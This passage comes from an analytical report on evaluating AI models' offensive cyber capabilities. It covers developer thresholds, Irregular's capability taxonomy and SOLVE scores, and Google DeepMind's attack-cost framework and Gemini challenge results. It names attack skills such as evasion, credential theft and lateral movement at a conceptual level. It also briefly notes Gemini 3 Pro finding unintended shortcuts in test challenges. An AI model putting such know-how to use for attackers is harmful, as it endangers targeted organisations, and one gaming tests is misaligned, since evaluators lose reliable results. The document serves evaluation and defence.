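| Information disclosure | Exposing data to outsiders | The customer records leave the company |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | Does not occur |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining permissions one should not have | A mere invoice gets to run code |

STRIDE helps developers spot kinds of harm they have forgotten, but it doesn't grade attackers or tasks. To add that grading to the threat model, the Forum recommends stating the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and the attacker's level, from novice to advanced persistent threat. A finished scenario specifies the attacker, flaws, techniques, stages and estimated impact, and the developer then looks for bottlenecks in it.

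It is less clear how many companies work this way. The PDF of the Frontier Model Forum report recommends that companies "should articulate clear kill chains", while the web version says that they often do. The difference matters to anyone who cites the report as evidence that these frameworks are in regular use.

### How developers set their thresholds

A threshold is the point at which a developer has promised to take further steps, such as running more tests or adding safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum finds two main types for cybersecurity. One is reached when a model lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other when a model carries out whole attacks alone. The Forum's report reproduces its members' wording of their thresholds as of February 2026.

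| Threshold | Attacker who gets the help | What the model contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderately skilled, for instance with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive work | Material help in discovering valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation |
| Microsoft, High | Low-to-medium skilled | Meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| Microsoft, Critical | Low-skilled, or expert and well-resourced | Meaningful help with major flaws for the first; new strategies against hardened targets for the second |
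| OpenAI, High | Not specified | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not specified | Develops zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems "without human intervention", or devises and executes new attacks from a broad goal |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Not specified | Enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

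Amazon's threshold most clearly resembles a step on an attacker scale, whether or not Amazon had a particular scale in mind. Someone with an undergraduate's understanding is at about Tier II, and the ability to discover valuable new flaws distinguishes Tier III. The threshold therefore describes a model helping someone move from Tier II to Tier III. Microsoft's levels are similar, but its Critical level, unusually, also covers help for experts. The Forum notes that most frameworks concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally do not discuss what the most capable groups could do with AI, although those groups could cause the greatest harm.

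OpenAI defines its threshold by what the model does and how well protected the target is. An evaluator can build hardened systems and see whether a model breaks into them, though someone still has to decide what counts as "reasonably hardened" and how many systems are "many". Google DeepMind's threshold is "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". This is closer to what the public cares about but much harder to test, because the company has to estimate how many attackers would use the model, how much it would help them and what damage would follow.

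The Forum acknowledges that words such as "meaningful" and "material" leave room for judgement. A developer could leave less room by stating the increase in attacker capability in RAND's terms, for example that an OC1 operation with the model's help achieves what would otherwise take an OC3 operation. None of the thresholds in the Forum's table does this.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model can reach this level either by producing exploits or by planning and carrying out entire attacks, so the level alone does not show which kinds of work Astra does at an expert standard. It also does not imply success at every task, as Astra's mixed results on V8 flaws suggest.

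### One model, several tiers

RAND acknowledges that its levels simplify the differences between attackers by combining funding, expertise, number of staff, existing access and infrastructure into one scale. By definition, attackers at each level can do everything that those at lower levels can.

This works reasonably well for human organisations because the five usually grow together. An agency that can pay 100 specialists can also rent servers, wait a year and buy an exploit it lacks. A person who can find an unknown flaw in a document reader can normally also write a passable phishing email.

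An AI model does not have to follow this pattern. It might find flaws as well as a Tier III attacker but fail when moving from one machine to another, which a Tier II attacker could do. The model would be in Tier III if rated by its best ability and Tier I if rated by its worst. An average would put it in Tier II, which describes neither ability. Separate ratings for each ability would be longer but more accurate. Some companies rate something narrower than the whole model. Google DeepMind grades test challenges by difficulty, and Anthropic gives accounts a risk score.

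AI models also provide some of the skill and labour bundled into the tiers, but not the stolen logins, bribed employees or altered hardware. According to the Defense Science Board, much of the difference between Tiers III and IV is scale, since Tier IV attackers work in larger and better organised teams. Copies of a model can work around the clock on many targets at once, so AI may blur this boundary fairly early. The step to Tier V probably depends more on influence over factories and suppliers, which a model doesn't have by itself, though it could help an attacker who does.

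RAND's wording partly avoids this problem. It defines a level by operations roughly comparable to those of a team of a given size, so one person with a capable model could in principle run an OC3 operation. But an evaluator would need to know what ten professionals could achieve against the same target in several months, and that experiment would be very expensive. Comparisons with one expert over a few days are cheaper but provide little evidence about OC3.

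The gain also depends on what the attacker already has. A criminal who has bought an employee's login may need help only once inside the network. An intelligence service with its own stock of exploits gains little from another one but might benefit from the extra labour. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how to weigh a small gain for many novices against a large gain for a single group. The Board drew its tiers as a pyramid, with vast numbers of attackers at the bottom and a few states at the top. A model that lifted thousands of people from Tier I to Tier III would widen the pyramid at Tier III without adding anyone to the top.

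## Irregular's taxonomy of AI cyber capabilities

To rate a model's abilities separately, an evaluator needs a list of them, such as Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, wrote it in 2024 for its own tests and issued the current version, 1.1, in April 2025. The company had AI models in mind from the start, whereas the Kill Chain, ATT&CK and the attacker tiers began as descriptions of human attackers.

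Irregular sells evaluations to AI developers. OpenAI brought Irregular in to test GPT-5, Google DeepMind has used its challenges, and several leading developers use its evaluation platform, according to Irregular. OpenAI (2026) also names it as a testing partner in a post about a misconfigured Irregular test that let models reach the public internet. The company gains if developers adopt its categories or conclude that older tests are no longer enough. However, anyone can check the logic of the taxonomy, unlike that of the company's private tests.

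### Capabilities, domains and strengths

Irregular defines a capability as the ability to apply security knowledge and know-how to reach a goal. It aims to measure what models can do in practice, not what they know. A domain is the setting in which a model uses a capability, including the environment and its obstacles.

Irregular's example is reconnaissance, which is very different before an attack and after the attacker has a foothold in the network. In the invoice intrusion, the attacker first searches public sources to find out who does the company's accounts, and later searches the accountant's computer to find out where the customer records are. The two searches have similar goals, but success at the first is weak evidence of success at the second.

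Irregular doesn't apply this distinction consistently. Its list of capabilities treats public and internal reconnaissance as two sub-capabilities, and its list of domains has no entries for "before entry" and "after entry". The domains it lists are critical infrastructure and industrial control systems, mobile devices, long-running operations against a network, and supply chains. Irregular says these overlap. For example, a year-long operation against a power company that began through one of its software suppliers would belong to three of them. An evaluator can therefore tag a test with every domain it belongs to, but can't always assign it to only one.

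Irregular calls its third category cyber-strengths. These are skills, knowledge or access that let an attacker carry out far more attacks or break into targets that would otherwise be safe. Examples include breaking a common encryption method, inserting a backdoor into a widely used technical standard, and obtaining Microsoft's internal documentation of Windows. A model might be able to break the encryption alone, but it would have the documentation only if somebody supplied it or the model stole it. As with RAND's levels, it helps to record such access separately from skill.

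### Five capabilities

The main part of the taxonomy has five top-level capabilities and 12 sub-capabilities.

| Capability | Sub-capabilities | What a test might examine |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence gathering and reconnaissance | Public reconnaissance; internal reconnaissance | Building a profile of an organisation from public sources; understanding a network from files found inside it |
| Tool and malware development | Malware and tool development | Writing programs made for attacks; setting up the servers they communicate with |
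| Execution and tool usage | Use of security tools; "living off the land", which means using what is already on the victim's systems | Choosing the right tool for a task; moving through a network with built-in programs and stored passwords |
| Operational security | Evading discovery; adapting to the target; evading forensics and attribution | Working without setting off alarms; leaving investigators little evidence of who was responsible |
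| Infection vectors | Vulnerability research; vulnerability exploitation; vulnerability discovery and identification; social engineering and credential harvesting | Finding a flaw in code; turning it into a working exploit; recognising a vulnerable version of a program; deceiving an employee |

Irregular intends the top level to cover the major capabilities, but the levels below it list only notable examples. A developer could therefore test for all 12 sub-capabilities and still miss something important.

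One example under internal reconnaissance is deciding what information to gather. The model has administrator access to an employee's computer and an objective, such as reaching a certain database, and must work out which information would help and where to find it. In the invoice intrusion, the computer would be the accountant's and the objective the customer records.

To turn this into a test, an evaluator has to build the network, decide what to tell the model and set a rule for success, such as identifying the file server and finding a working login for it within 50 commands. Irregular's examples don't specify these details. Many are about how good a model is at something, which implies a scale, but the taxonomy doesn't provide one.

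### Capabilities beside stages and tactics

The following comparison is this report's, not Irregular's. It matches the capabilities with the seven Kill Chain stages and the 15 tactics that MITRE currently lists for company networks.

| Irregular's capability | Cyber Kill Chain stages | ATT&CK tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence gathering and reconnaissance | Reconnaissance; part of actions on objectives | Reconnaissance; Discovery; part of Collection |
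| Tool and malware development | Weaponization; preparation for installation and for command and control | Part of Resource Development; part of Command and Control |
| Execution and tool usage | Installation; most of actions on objectives | Execution; Persistence; Privilege Escalation; Credential Access; Lateral Movement; Collection; Exfiltration; Impact |
| Operational security | None | Stealth; Defense Impairment only loosely |
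| Infection vectors | Part of weaponization; delivery; exploitation | Initial Access; parts of Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Execution and Privilege Escalation |

Execution and tool usage spans eight tactics, more than half of the total. Irregular names six of them as typical goals of this capability. The taxonomy therefore gives more detail on how an attacker gets in than on what happens next. The Kill Chain has the same imbalance because Hutchins and colleagues wanted defenders to concentrate on the early stages. Irregular's taxonomy has it because it groups actions by the skill they require, and running the right tool is arguably one skill whether the attacker wants to stay in a network or copy data out of it.

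That seems plausible for people, but it is a guess about models. A model might copy files reliably but struggle to move between machines, and a single score for execution and tool usage would hide the difference. Evaluators can test the guess by checking whether models that do well on one kind of task in the group also do well on the others.

Two ATT&CK tactics, Defense Impairment and Command and Control, have no clear counterpart in Irregular's taxonomy. Irregular's examples of operational security are about avoiding detection, and none involves disabling or damaging a security system, which MITRE now calls Defense Impairment. The taxonomy covers building command and control, under malware development, but not operating it. Irregular also assesses whether a model can obscure who was behind an attack, which has no corresponding stage in the Kill Chain or tactic in ATT&CK.

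### The invoice intrusion as a list of capabilities

| What the attacker has to do | Capability | Sub-capability |
|---|---|---|
| Find out who does the accounts | Reconnaissance | Public reconnaissance |
| Find the flaw in the document reader | Infection vectors | Vulnerability research |
| Write a file that exploits it | Infection vectors | Vulnerability exploitation |
| Write the code that the file runs | Tool and malware development | Malware and tool development |
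| Persuade the accountant to open the invoice | Infection vectors | Social engineering |
| Take the stored passwords | Execution and tool usage | Security tools or living off the land |
| Work out where the customer records are | Reconnaissance | Internal reconnaissance |
| Log in to the file server and copy the records | Execution and tool usage | Living off the land |
| Avoid notice throughout | Operational security | Evading discovery |

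This list includes work that leaves little trace, such as finding the flaw and working out where the records are. It also changes with the attacker. Someone who bought the exploit in a $200 kit doesn't need the capabilities in the second, third and fourth rows, only enough skill to use the kit. An analyst using ATT&CK would change only how the attacker obtained the exploit and code the rest of the intrusion the same way. The capability list therefore better distinguishes a novice with a good tool from an expert, which matters if the tool is an AI model.

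The last row is less certain. The file server's administrator noticed nothing because the password was correct, so the attacker may have stayed hidden without any skill in evasion. Similarly, a model that triggers no alarms in an evaluation doesn't necessarily show operational security, especially in a cyber range with no defenders.

### Why version 1.1 separates known flaws from new ones

Version 1.1 made one change to the categories, adding a sub-capability called vulnerability discovery and identification. The name is confusing because the sub-capability covers flaws that are already public, while finding unknown flaws falls under vulnerability research.

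Irregular describes the new sub-capability as detecting known flaws and understanding their relevance in a given situation. A model might work out whether a service runs a vulnerable version, find all the devices on the internet with a certain flaw, or decide which of several flaws offers the best chance of entry. Research means finding mistakes in code, and exploitation means using a flaw to reach a technical goal, so neither covers this work. Irregular attributes the update to its growing understanding of evaluation and of how models behave in security environments, but doesn't describe the observations that led to the change.

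The separation makes sense because a combined score for "finding vulnerabilities" would hide the difference between recognising a known flaw and discovering a new one. If the invoice attacker uses a published flaw that the company hasn't patched, they have to learn which document reader the company uses and recognise that the version is out of date, but they don't have to discover a new flaw. The same difference separates Tier II from Tier III on the Defense Science Board's scale.

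Benchmarks built from published flaws can also blur the distinction between research and identification. A model that breaks into a CVE-Bench application without a description of the flaw may have found it by analysing the application, or may have recognised the version and recalled its known flaw. An evaluator would have to read the logs or use unpublished flaws to tell the difference.

The new category also overlaps with public reconnaissance, which includes studying a target's internet-facing systems for openings. Two evaluators could easily put the same test in different categories.

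### What Irregular leaves out

Irregular excludes general coding for three reasons. First, there is no clear boundary between security skills and the general skills that go with them, so an evaluator who included coding might also have to include English. Second, security tests already test coding indirectly, for example when a model has to write a program to sort through network records. Third, the industry already tests coding extensively.

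The boundary argument is sound, though Irregular made an exception for malware development, which it concedes in a footnote overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. The argument about indirect testing is weaker. If a model fails a network test because it can't write the sorting program, the result will look like a lack of security skill. An evaluator can detect this by giving the model a ready-made program in a second run and comparing the two results.

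Irregular excludes planning and orchestration because they are not unique to cybersecurity. It acknowledges that they affect several threat scenarios, that weakness in them commonly holds AI systems back, and that its own staff monitor them during tests. This is the least convincing exclusion. An ability that often decides whether an attack succeeds belongs in an assessment of offensive capability, even if it is also useful in other fields. Being unique to cybersecurity is a good criterion for a list of security skills, but it has little to do with danger. Some planning is also specific to cybersecurity, such as deciding whether to use a stolen password now if the login might alert a defender.

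Irregular's later paper *CyScenarioBench*, which presents a benchmark of multi-step attacks, similarly calls orchestration the "distinguishing competency". Anthropic associates orchestration with the most dangerous attackers it has observed.

Irregular also leaves out the use of human agents and purchases on criminal markets, because it considers that other types of evaluation cover them, such as those for autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). ARA concerns whether a model could obtain resources and keep itself running without human help. Leaving these abilities out is reasonable if other evaluations do test them. But a test of whether a model can earn money and rent a server does not show whether it can find and buy an accountant's password, and a model that bought one would not need most of the capabilities in the "infection vectors" category.

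### SOLVE, a score for difficulty

The taxonomy doesn't distinguish between exploiting a vulnerability in a classroom exercise and exploiting one in a modern browser. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* (2025) presents a scoring system meant to make that distinction. The company wanted to report, for example, that a model reliably solves challenges at level 3, struggles at level 5 and fails at level 7, without first paying people to attempt every challenge.

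A judge who knows the solution rates four things: how hard the code is to read and analyse, how hard the flaw is to find, how hard the exploit is to write, and how much specialist knowledge the challenge requires. A formula combines the four ratings into one score, which is usually close to the highest rating. Challenges that score below 4 suit a newcomer to security research, those from 4 to 6.9 an experienced researcher, and those from 7 to 8.9 an expert. Scores from 9 to 10 call for the best people in the field.

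SOLVE avoids two of the problems with using CVSS to measure ability. It counts the time-consuming search for a flaw towards the score, and protections that the attacker has to defeat raise the score, whereas they lower a CVSS score. SOLVE also rates a whole challenge rather than a flaw alone, because the same flaw is easier to exploit if the solver has the source code or a hint. The judge has to know about a flaw to rate the search for it, so SOLVE can't be used to grade an open-ended hunt for new flaws until someone has found them.

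Irregular checked SOLVE scores against 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian hacking competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. The scores accounted for about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved a challenge and 72% of the variation in how quickly the first team solved it, both on logarithmic scales. They also accounted for 79% of the variation in the organisers' difficulty labels.

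These are good results for a first version, but the sample is small and Irregular chose the challenges. All 16 came from one competition, so the check doesn't test whether SOLVE's scores are comparable across sources, which is its main claimed advantage. Irregular acknowledges that experts may score the same challenge differently and that what is hard for people may not be hard for models. The second problem is more serious because more careful scoring would not fix it.

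### From single challenges to whole operations

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* (2026) extends the score to attacks with many steps. It lists six capabilities and 21 sub-capabilities, and it reverses two decisions made in the taxonomy.

| Taxonomy, version 1.1 | SOLVE+, version 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Intelligence gathering and reconnaissance | Kept |
| Tool and malware development | Dropped, because it breaks down into software engineering, operational security and work on vulnerabilities |
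| Execution and tool usage | No category of its own |
| Operational security | Kept |
| Infection vectors | Divided into vulnerability research, exploit development and social engineering |
| Planning and orchestration excluded | Added as "planning, orchestration and operational diversity" |

The treatment of lateral movement shows why Irregular could drop execution from its taxonomy. Irregular cares whether a model can find the password to another machine, which is reconnaissance, and use it without raising an alarm, which is operational security. It has little interest in whether the model can log in once it has the password. The sub-capability that version 1.1 added also has no separate place and probably now falls mostly under reconnaissance.

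Evaluators score each step before any model attempts it, using written descriptions of each level. On the scale for how widely an attacker has to search, finding an email address on a social media profile scores 2, and searching a compromised computer's files and shared folders for stored passwords scores 3. These examples closely resemble the two searches in the invoice intrusion, so evaluators can use SOLVE+ to score reconnaissance before and after entry on the same scale.

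Five of the capabilities get a score for every step, and these combine as follows:

step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + e^c₃ + e^c₄ + e^c₅ − 4)

Here c₁ to c₅ are the five scores. The hardest capability contributes most to a step's total. A step with 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security comes to 3.2, and one with two scores of 3.0 comes to 3.7. The same kind of formula then combines the step totals, and one fifth of the orchestration score is added to the result.

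Irregular's worked example is MITRE's ten-step imitation of APT29, a group widely linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest step, lateral movement, scores 3.4, so every step is within the newcomer's range. But the whole scenario scores 5.4, a level that requires an experienced researcher. Orchestration, which scores 4.2, accounts for 0.84 of the two-point difference, and combining the steps accounts for the rest.

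The total depends on how the evaluator divides the attack into steps. Five steps scored 3.0 each combine to 4.6, and ten combine to 5.3, before accounting for orchestration. If an evaluator splits a step of 3.0 into two equal steps, the total stays the same only if each scores about 2.4. A judge working from written descriptions has no reason to choose that number. Irregular calls the total coarse and recommends reading the scores for individual capabilities and steps.

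The weight for orchestration is also a judgement. Orchestration can add at most two points, which Irregular calls its best current estimate based on its data. That may be right for a skilled person, who can fairly easily combine steps they have already mastered, but it could be far too few for a model that can do each step yet loses track of the operation.

Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024) uses a separate grid of attackers and types of help to cover who would benefit from a model's abilities, which the taxonomy does not address. For example, the concern is that a model would enable a technical person without security expertise to run a whole attack, and a specialised criminal group to access hardened targets.

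Irregular proposes using SOLVE+ to estimate uplift from difficulty. If a model completes a step at expert level, it gives its operator expert ability at that step, and the uplift is the difference between that ability and what the operator could do alone. This is a useful first estimate, but it assumes that the operator can get the same performance from the model as an evaluator, who chooses the task, provides the tools and sets up the scaffolding. A novice may not know which task to set or notice when the model has gone wrong, and only a study with novices would show how much of the estimated uplift they get.

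## Google DeepMind's evaluation along the attack chain

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Google DeepMind's Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) choose a set of typical attacks, find the stages that cost attackers most, test models on the skills those stages require, and estimate from the results how far AI lowers the cost of each stage. Irregular's difficulty scores do not show how much an attacker would save by giving a task to a model, because a tedious task can account for more of an attack's cost than a hard one.

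Google DeepMind's researchers thought existing tests gave defenders too little practical guidance. If a model does well on a CTF challenge in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), a company's security team cannot tell from the score whether to buy protection against reverse engineering, change its plans for handling incidents, or do nothing. The researchers also thought that developers picked their tests ad hoc and missed whole phases of an attack. They liked the Cyber Kill Chain and ATT&CK because defenders already use both to decide where to spend limited money. But these frameworks were not designed with AI-assisted attackers in mind, as Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) point out in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, so the team also asked where AI makes an attack faster, cheaper or easier.

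### The cost-collapse argument

Some stages of an attack have always been slow, expensive or beyond most attackers' abilities. Finding a zero-day flaw, for example, can take specialists months. This limits how many people can carry out sophisticated attacks and how often. If a model does much of the work, such a stage could take far less time, money and skill, and many more people could carry out attacks that only a few groups could manage before. Rodriguez and colleagues consider this the main risk from advanced AI in cybersecurity.

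The time a model saves an attacker depends on which stage of the attack it speeds up. Suppose the invoice attacker spends 60 days finding and exploiting the flaw in the document reader and one day on the email to the accountant. A model that writes the email instantly shortens the 61-day attack by less than 2%, while one that halves the work on the flaw shortens it by 49%.

To track such changes, Rodriguez and colleagues propose a "basket of cyber goods", a set of typical attacks priced at what they cost the attacker. The idea comes from economics, where statisticians measure inflation by pricing the same basket of goods, such as bread, rent and fuel, at different dates and weighting each item by how much households spend on it. If a new model makes the basket of attacks much cheaper, attacks will probably become more common. The researchers would update the basket periodically as attackers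 change their habits, just as statisticians replace goods that people no longer buy.

### What is in the basket

The researchers drew on over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had linked to actors from more than 20 countries, and on the group's wider data about incidents. They chose seven types of attack for their likelihood and potential harm:

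- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a system with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept the traffic between two parties
- SQL injection
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants code in a web page so that it runs in visitors' browsers

Some of what the paper calls attack chains are single methods, such as SQL injection and cross-site scripting. Another, the zero-day attack, is defined only by how new the flaw is. An attacker might use SQL injection to enter a network and then spend months inside it, or to copy a website's database and leave without installing anything. The cost of a "SQL injection attack" at the installation stage therefore depends on which attack the researchers have in mind.

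The types also overlap. The paper gives the computer worm Stuxnet as an example of a zero-day attack and the worm WannaCry as an example of malware, although Stuxnet was malware too. An overall index of attack costs could therefore count some attacks twice. It would also need weights. If phishing is a thousand times as common as zero-day attacks, a fall in its cost affects many more victims, but a zero-day attack may do far more damage. The researchers considered likelihood and harm when they chose the seven types, but they did not turn these judgements into weights.

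A more basic limit is that the 12,000 recorded attempts show what attackers tried to do with the models of the time, and people mostly ask a tool for things it might plausibly do. The record is therefore good evidence of current misuse but a weaker guide to what attackers would do with a model that could reliably find zero-day flaws.

### What each stage costs

The team looked for bottlenecks in two ways. It first listed candidates using phase-by-phase reconstructions of real attacks from Mandiant, Google's incident response and threat intelligence business. For phishing, the candidates were gathering information about the target, creating the malicious file or link, and getting it to the victim. The researchers wanted to account for the time, labour and specialist knowledge an attack requires, and the difficulty of repeating it on a larger scale.

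The researchers then asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate what it would take for a Google security specialist of median skill to repeat thirteen famous attacks without AI. The attacks dated from 2010 onwards and included Stuxnet, WannaCry, the theft of customer data from the credit agency Equifax, and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. For every Kill Chain stage, the experts estimated a range for the days of work and the direct expenses, and said how confident they were. Each expert assessed two attacks. Seven attacks received two sets of estimates, and the other six received one, which another expert then reviewed anonymously.

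The researchers converted the days into money using a salary of $500,000, and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the estimated total.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of the cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
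| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

The result for weaponization is the clearest. Its average cost equals about five months of one specialist's pay at the assumed salary. The figure for actions on objectives is much less stable, because the SolarWinds attack alone accounts for most of it. Without SolarWinds, the average falls from $525,000 to $16,500 and the share falls to 11.0%.

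The 10% rule is easy to meet. If an attack's cost were spread evenly across all seven stages, each would account for about 14%, and all of them would count as bottlenecks. A large share of the cost is also not quite what most people mean by a bottleneck. Elsewhere in the paper, Rodriguez and colleagues define it as a stage where the attacker faces serious hurdles and the defender has a better chance of stopping the attack. A stage that takes a Google specialist little time can be impossible for a novice. Because the survey shows where an expert's time goes, it is better suited to estimating how many more attacks skilled people could carry out than how many unskilled people could join them.

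The same figures limit the cost-collapse argument. If a model reduced the cost of weaponization to zero, the average attack would still cost about 64% as much as before. A skilled attacker's total cost can collapse only if AI takes over several stages, but help with weaponization alone could make the whole attack possible for a novice who could do everything except build the exploit.

### Fifty challenges for Gemini 2.0 Flash

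The team took 50 CTF challenges from Irregular's private library. In some, the model had to find and exploit a flaw in a single service or machine. In others, it had to act without alerting detection software, or reach a broader goal in a simulated network. The challenges were unpublished, so the model could not have learned the solutions in training, but outsiders cannot inspect the challenges.

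In early 2025, the researchers tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that Google has since replaced. The model could run up to 30 commands per attempt, and an attempt counted as a success if the flag appeared anywhere in the model's commands, their output or its answers. The researchers used both their own scaffolding and Irregular's.

| Difficulty | What the challenges required | Solved |
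|---|---|---|
| Strawman | Following basic instructions | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | Exploiting common flaws in a new setting | 4 of 8 |
| Medium | Several steps, such as combining two exploits | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | Several different insights and substantial programming | 1 of 12 |

That makes 11 of 50 solved. The paper's introduction puts the total at 12, six of them easy and none hard. It also reports that 209 of 1,270 attempts succeeded, or 16%. The researchers concluded that the model could neither carry out a whole attack nor help much with a high-impact one, which either total supports. They also concluded that AI at the time mainly let attackers work faster and on a larger scale.

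The scores for separate skills need more care. The paper gives them as percentages, and the last two columns below are arithmetic.

| Skill | Success rate | Challenges that fit the rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational security | 40% | 6 of 15 | 16% to 68% |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 | 0.3% to 48% |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% | 1 of 16 | 0.2% to 30% |

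Groups of 15, 10, 9 and 16 add up to 50 challenges, 11 of them solved, and both totals match the results by difficulty exactly. This would be quite a coincidence if the groups had other sizes, but it does not prove these sizes are right. The paper describes its scores as percentages of successful attempts, and the groups could overlap because each challenge tests "at least one" bottleneck skill.

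If the group sizes are right, the model solved one reconnaissance challenge, and one more would have doubled its score to 22%. The confidence intervals are wide and all overlap, even assuming that each group is a random sample of the challenges someone could set for that skill. The largest gap is between operational security and vulnerability exploitation. If the model were equally good at both, a gap this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and comparing six pairs of skills makes such a gap more likely to appear in at least one. The data suggest that the model was better at operational security than at vulnerability exploitation, but they cannot support a ranking of all four skills.

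Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that the model did better at operational security because those challenges need fewer long sequences of perfectly typed commands. This fits the mistakes they saw, as the model often used the wrong options, invented parameters, or repeated small variations of a generic approach. Difficulty could also explain some of the gap. Six of the 11 challenges the model solved were strawman or easy, so a group with more of these would have a higher score regardless of the skill it tested.

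None of the benchmark's four skill groups covers deceiving people, although phishing is one of the seven attack types. Flynn and colleagues' statement that the challenges cover the entire attack chain is therefore only loosely true. A later set of challenges was meant to cover all seven types.

### From scores to costs

The last step is to estimate from the scores how much AI lowers the attacker's costs. The paper presents the estimate as a heat map, with attack types as rows and Kill Chain stages as columns. The map has only six rows because it omits cross-site scripting. Its caption says it illustrates "potential cost reduction" based on evaluations of current models. The researchers inferred these savings from challenge scores and did not measure the time or money people spent on an attack with and without the model.

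Nobody knows how a model's solve rate on challenges converts into time saved on an attack. Suppose a specialist needs 100 days for a stage, and a model solves 40% of the challenges for the relevant skill. The specialist might save 40 days, or almost none if the unsolved 60% contains all the slow work or if checking the model's output takes as long as doing the job. A challenge also counts as solved if one of many attempts succeeds, and the flag shows which one. A real attacker often has no such signal, and the failed attempts may alert the victim.

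Matching challenges to stages introduces further errors. The paper lists the techniques that its tests cover at each stage, and some are in odd places:

- Exploiting a public-facing application and using valid accounts are both under weaponization. ATT&CK treats them as ways into a network, not as preparation for an attack.
- Exploitation for privilege escalation is under delivery, although an attacker normally needs some access to a machine before trying to gain more.
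- Kerberoasting, a way of obtaining passwords from inside a Windows network, is under exploitation, next to flaws that let an attacker in.
- "Domain controller", under installation, is a type of server, not a technique.

This is partly because the Kill Chain has no good place for most of what happens after entry, but it still affects the results. If a model logs in with a stolen password and an evaluator counts this under weaponization, that stage, which has the largest average share of the cost, will seem to cost less than before, even though the model has built nothing.

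The paper's main recommendation to other evaluators is also hard to reconcile with its cost estimates. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that existing tests neglect evasion and persistence (keeping access to a machine), where AI could help attackers a great deal. They say the model's strong results there matter mostly in the installation and command-and-control stages. Their experts estimated that these stages took the smallest average shares of an attack's cost. Making both free would cut the cost of the average attack by less than 10%.

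There is still a good case for testing evasion, because the experts in the survey priced only successful attacks, and real attackers also pay for failed ones. Suppose an attack costs $100,000 and succeeds one time in four. Each success then costs $400,000 on average. If better evasion raises the success rate to one in two, the cost per success falls to $200,000, even though no stage has become cheaper. An estimate of the total cost therefore has to include the chance that defenders stop the attack, as well as the cost of each stage.

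### How Google has tested later models

Google soon began using the 50 challenges in its safety tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Google ran them alongside three older sets of CTF challenges, which tested whether a model could attack on its own. The new set, by then called the "key skills" benchmark, tested how much a model could help an attacker. It covered reconnaissance, tool development, tool usage and operational security.

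By November 2025, Google had retired the older sets because they added little information. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows that the company still used both stages and bottlenecks. It had studied more than ten high-impact attacks, split each into the seven Kill Chain stages, and asked one or two experts per attack what each stage cost. It also estimated how much of each stage AI could foreseeably automate. This is closer to a cost estimate than the heat map was, but it is still a judgement. Google used the estimates to interpret its test results and judge how well its safeguards would work.

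Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. On two of the 11 it found an unintended shortcut, but Google's experts read the logs and thought it could probably have solved both as intended. Scores on the original version of the benchmark were close to the maximum within a year.

Google DeepMind cautions that these results are not strictly comparable. It made 10 to 30 attempts per challenge with the 2.0 models, 100 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75 with Gemini 3 Pro. A challenge counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, so more attempts tend to raise the score. A model with a 2% chance per attempt has about a 40% chance of solving a challenge in 25 attempts and a 78% chance in 75. Gemini 3 Pro outscored Gemini 2.5 Pro despite having fewer attempts, but it also had a higher step limit and better tools, including web search. Google chose to measure each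 new model as well as it could instead of keeping the conditions the same. That is sensible for deciding whether a model is dangerous, but measuring progress from one model to the next requires consistent conditions.

Google had expected the challenges to become too easy, so it worked with the same outside company on a harder set of 13. Each simulates a whole attack, in which a model might have to study the target, exploit a flaw, explore the network and then exploit another flaw. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google cited this preliminary result when it concluded that the model had passed its early-warning level for cyberattacks but not the threshold itself.

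The two results together show that a model can do nearly all the difficult parts of an attack in separate tests and still fail to put one together. But the zero result is less reassuring than it seems, because Google's threshold concerns how much a model helps an attacker. According to the cost-collapse argument, help with only some of the stages is enough to make an attack cheaper.

Google has published less about its later models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a model card from February, reports that the model has more cyber capability than Gemini 3 Pro and is again above the early-warning level but below the threshold. It doesn't give the number of challenges solved. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, complains that Google ran its safety tests but released only a quick summary. The card also reports that Deep Think, a mode that spends more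 computation on each problem, performed considerably worse than the ordinary mode once Google took the cost of running it into account. Cost matters because attackers also have to pay for the model, and they may save nothing if it succeeds only at a high cost.

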